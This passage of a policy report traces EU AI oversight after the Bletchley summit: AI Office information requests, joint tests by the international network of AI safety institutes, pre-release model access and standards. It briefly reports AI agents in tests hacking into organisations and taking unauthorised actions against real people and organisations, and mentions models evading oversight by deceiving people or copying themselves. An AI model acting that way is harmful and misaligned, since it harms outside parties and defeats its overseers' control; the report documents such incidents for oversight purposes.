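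Recital 110 gives some support to a broad reading, since it recognises that systemic risks can arise throughout a model's life. The Bletchley Declaration's phrase "unintended issues of control" also describes the break-in rather well. But a recital can only help interpret an exemption, not remove it. If the exemption covers such tests, the most capable models could fall outside the reporting rules when their developers understand them least.

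In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests for information, and listed the subjects as security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of use. She had named the same subjects in August, so she was probably talking about the same requests and not a new investigation. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had hacked into three organisations during tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a second-hand account of the Euronews story, the AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient.

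Axel Voss, a German member of Parliament and an ally of von der Leyen, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that several civil society groups, two members of Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders in November. They asked the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims. In the example above, the company itself counts the 3 × 10^25 operations and tests the model.

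The Commission had announced no fines under these rules by early December 2026. In November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

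## Shared testing and shared science after the summit

The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic concern incidents that have already happened. At Bletchley Park, governments also discussed how to find dangerous capabilities before a model is released. A smaller group met about this on the second day, and the British chair published the group's conclusions in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

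The group consisted of ten countries, the EU, and ten companies or parts of companies. China, which had endorsed the Declaration the day before, is not on the list. The participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society, both before and after release. Nobody signed the text, and no company promises in it to give anyone access to a model. But the British press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, presented it as a plan that both sides had agreed, and Sunak called it a historic agreement.

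The governments planned to invest in public capacity for testing, "depending on their circumstances", and to share the results with countries where a model would be deployed, if they could do so safely. They also planned to exchange staff, collaborate on research, work towards common methods, and "in due course" develop shared standards. Britain's contribution was its new AI Safety Institute (AISI), which it renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025.

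### Why the EU had a small share

Governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries". Eight of the ten companies on the list were American, Google DeepMind is based in London, and Mistral AI, from Paris, was the only one from the EU. Read literally, the passage makes the United States responsible for most of the models that Europeans use, and the EU only for Mistral. Even the EU's responsibility for Mistral is doubtful, since France also took part. As in the Declaration, a footnote counts the EU as a country only within its powers, which exclude national security, one of the main subjects of the planned tests.

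Two other passages were more useful to the EU. Under the first, the arrangement is "without prejudice" to governments' responsibility to protect their citizens where models are deployed. This left room for the AI Act, which applies to general-purpose models on the EU market wherever their developers are based. Without the clause, an American company might have argued that the EU had accepted Washington as the proper overseer. That argument would have been legally weak, since the statement binds nobody, but useful to lobbyists. The second passage, a plan to share results, suited the EU because it uses many frontier models but builds few.

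In the press release, von der Leyen repeated her four pillars and did not mention the new British institute. France offered to contribute testing facilities from an EU funding programme. The German government was "interestedly taking notice".

### What the EU signed in Seoul

The Commission asked for approval to sign three non-binding texts at the next summit, held in Seoul in May 2024. Member states had more say than before Bletchley. According to the Council of the EU, the Commission showed drafts to a working group on 8 May, delegations sent comments, and the final versions of 13 May reflected those comments. The ambassadors were also asked to allow later changes that did not affect the substance of the EU's positions.

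The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) is the most closely connected to testing of the three texts. Its signatories, the same ten countries and the EU, acknowledged the testing statement. They intended to make their methods compatible, share information about models, monitor incidents, and build an international network to speed up the science of AI safety.

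In their declaration, the leaders supported safety institutes and other relevant institutions, "including supervisory bodies". The term "supervisory body" fits the AI Office much better than "safety institute" does, because the Office enforces a law.

Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU were more specific about the dangers. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in Paris. The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations doesn't measure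 these abilities, since a model can be well above it without being able to help anybody build a weapon.

### The Network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, chaired by the United States. The U.S. Department of Commerce listed ten initial members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the founding text in Seoul and were potential members, but Kenya took the final place, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). France therefore has its own seat in addition to the EU's, while Germany and Italy are represented only through the EU's AI Office. Germany has since made its own arrangement with Britain, in a joint statement on AI safety and security that UK AISI published in June 2026.

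The AI Office had a substantial part in the first meeting, where it coordinated the Network's statement on risk assessment with the British institute, according to the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024). The members agreed that assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, iterative and reproducible, and should involve many kinds of participants. Few people would object to these principles, but they don't specify how to run a test. Governments and foundations also announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, but the Americans did not list the EU among the funders.

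The Network's most practical work has been three joint tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) gives the best overview of them. It records what each member did, based on the published reports.

| Results published | Models | Subject | Leaders | AI Office's recorded role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, invented answers, performance across languages | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | None documented |
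| Paris, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in the language tests | Harmful answers in ten languages; cybersecurity | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Joined discussions and contributed to the cybersecurity analysis |
| Vancouver, July 2025 | Not named | AI agents: data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity | Singapore, United Kingdom | Ran cybersecurity tests and analysed the records |

Mistral Large was the only model from an EU company, and Singapore ran the main tests on it. The AI Office's role in that exercise is poorly documented, so the office may have done more than the table shows.

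### What the tests found

The members mainly wanted to learn how to test, and were less interested in ranking models. The cybersecurity part of the Vancouver exercise, in which the AI Office did the most, is a good example. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail.

The testers gave two AI agents hacking puzzles from two public collections, Intercode and Cybench. In each puzzle, the agent has to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated system. The testers then varied details of the set-up, such as the instructions, the tools available, the randomness of the model's output, and how much text it could process before stopping.

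Most of these changes made surprisingly little difference, and the choice of puzzles mattered far more. The better agent succeeded in about 68% of attempts on Intercode and about 11% on Cybench. A regulator can therefore learn very little from a model's success rate on hacking tasks without knowing which tasks were used.

Chance also affected the results. On 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles, one agent succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so a single attempt could easily miss a dangerous capability. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, which is useful to know for an office with few staff and a limited budget.

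Another finding from 2025, that neither agent gained much from processing more than a million tokens, may no longer hold. UK AISI reported in 2026 that raising the limits on computing power changes the capabilities evaluators measure, so best practice in this field can go out of date within a year.

The tests of data leaks and fraud exposed a different weakness, in automated grading. Evaluators often use one AI model to grade another because human review is slow and expensive. In the Vancouver exercise, according to Adan and colleagues, the automated graders disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader. They were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. English and French were the only official EU languages in the exercise, so it provides no evidence about how well automated graders work in others, such as Polish or Greek.

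Adan and colleagues distinguish between designing a test and running it. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record of it running any models. The AI Office ran models in one exercise but led none and contributed no new tasks or measures. Adan and colleagues call this "execution without design". They caution that reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than other members' work, and that members may have chosen to divide the work this way.

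The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) is more flattering but compatible with this. It notes that the office was one of only three members to run the cybersecurity tests. Running them was real technical work and probably helped prepare the office for evaluations under the AI Act, but it is a modest record for a body that von der Leyen wanted to help develop testing practices for the world.

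Adan and colleagues found no further joint test by the whole Network up to October 2026. Singapore and South Korea ran a follow-up by themselves, testing how agents handle sensitive data in 12 routine tasks, such as registering a new employee (*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, 2026).

### Access before release

The joint tests did not give the AI Office the early access to models that governments had discussed at Bletchley. The models in the San Francisco exercise and the Paris language tests were already public, and the Vancouver report does not name the models tested.

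The British institute has had much better access. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart published results from tests they had run on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026 it was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in configurations that customers could not buy, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Such access also carries risk. In the incident the headline refers to, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs.

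The AI Office does not appear to have announced any comparable test of an unreleased model. The EU's best-known success in getting access came in September 2026, when its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received Anthropic's Mythos 5. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported that ENISA received the model about three months after Anthropic had released it to selected partners. ENISA already had access to OpenAI's latest models. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) adds that Anthropic had promised the access three months earlier.

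By the time ENISA could start testing Mythos 5, it was no longer the newest version. Anthropic had launched version 5.1 on 1 September and withheld it from the agency, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). BDM also reports that in June the US government made Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to Mythos 5, then lifted the restriction. The testing statement had assigned models to the countries that develop them, and the suspension showed how much control such a country has. The EU can keep a model off its market, but it can't force the US government to allow foreign access.

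The plan to share results was supposed to reduce this imbalance. If Britain did share its findings about Mythos 5, Brussels evidently didn't consider them a substitute for its own tests of the model, since it kept negotiating.

Britain has done much better than the EU because it started earlier, and its institute had specialists and money before the AI Office existed. The institute also isn't a regulator, so it can't fine a company that gives it access to a model, whereas anything the AI Office finds could become evidence in a case against the company. Some developers may therefore give the office only what the law requires.

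The Commission can now run its own evaluations, and Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the AI Act may cover even models that a company never releases. If she is right, the AI Office wouldn't always have to wait for a launch to evaluate a model. Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, according to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026).

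Martino Lena doubts that access is enough. Developers still choose what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive, and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose that these are choices. She proposes a public classification of such decisions, which would make them visible without dictating what developers decide.

### Slow progress on standards

Shared testing standards would leave developers with fewer of these choices, but the Network is still some way from having them. In December 2025 it dropped the word "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The membership stayed the same, and Britain became the Network's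 coordinator.

The Network met again in Seoul in 2026, around the time it completed its first guidance on best practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance, which covers how to choose a benchmark, keep evaluations comparable, bring out a model's full abilities, and record what happened. The guidance is meant for outside evaluators and builds on a publication by NIST, the American standards agency. Singapore, Canada and France each wrote an accompanying article on an open question, such as how much evaluators should disclose. The AI Office is not among the authors named.

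The guidance is voluntary, and formal standards bodies have mostly worked on other problems. ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known international standard on AI, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems but doesn't explain how to test a model for dangerous capabilities. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC have concentrated on the AI Act's high-risk uses. The Act also allows for European standards on general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice is meant to fill the gap until they exist. Internationally accepted testing standards are therefore the least finished of von der Leyen's four pillars, except perhaps for the worldwide system of alerts.

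### The International AI Safety Report

The summit's scientific project had a clearer mandate and has produced more. In the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the chair announced that the EU and the countries represented, including China, would support an independent review of research on frontier AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it and provided the secretariat. The authors would summarise existing research without making policy recommendations, and a panel of government representatives would advise them.

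Juha Heikkilä, an adviser on AI at the Commission, represented the EU for the first editions of what became the International AI Safety Report. An interim version appeared in May 2024, before the Seoul summit. The first full edition came out in January 2025, followed by two shorter updates that autumn and a second full edition in February 2026.

In Seoul the EU and the other signatories of the statement of intent said they would use such assessments to "guide and align" their policies, where appropriate. The assessments most likely reached EU policy through people who also worked on the Code of Practice. Bengio chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, and Daniel Privitera, a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, was one of his vice-chairs. Both had just spent months reviewing the evidence and presumably drew on it when they moved on to the Code.

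It is harder to identify a rule that exists because of the International AI Safety Report. The four risks that the Code makes companies examine all have counterparts in the Report, but they were already in Recital 110 of the AI Act. The Act and the Report also use "systemic risk" differently. In the Act, the term can include help with a biological weapon. The Report classes that as a risk of malicious use and uses "systemic" for wider effects on society, such as job losses. An official who relied on the Report's conclusions about systemic risks in an enforcement decision could therefore make a serious mistake.

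### Paris and New Delhi

The summits continued, but frontier risks were no longer their main subject. In Paris in February 2025, the EU and about 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety, then addressed the integrity of information, access to AI, jobs and energy use. They did not set the thresholds for severe risk that ministers had hoped to propose by then.

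The United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government, which had hosted the first summit, complained, among other things, that the text of the third did not adequately address national security, one of Britain's main concerns. Von der Leyen announced a plan at the summit to mobilise €200 billion for investment in AI.

In New Delhi in February 2026, the EU endorsed a declaration on the impact of AI, and this time the United States, Britain and China did too. Secure and trustworthy AI was one of its seven themes, alongside skills, economic growth and wider access to computing power, and the governments relied on voluntary measures to promote it. Testing remained on the agenda in a narrower form, as several leading AI companies promised to improve their evaluations in more languages, a problem the Network had been working on since its first joint test.
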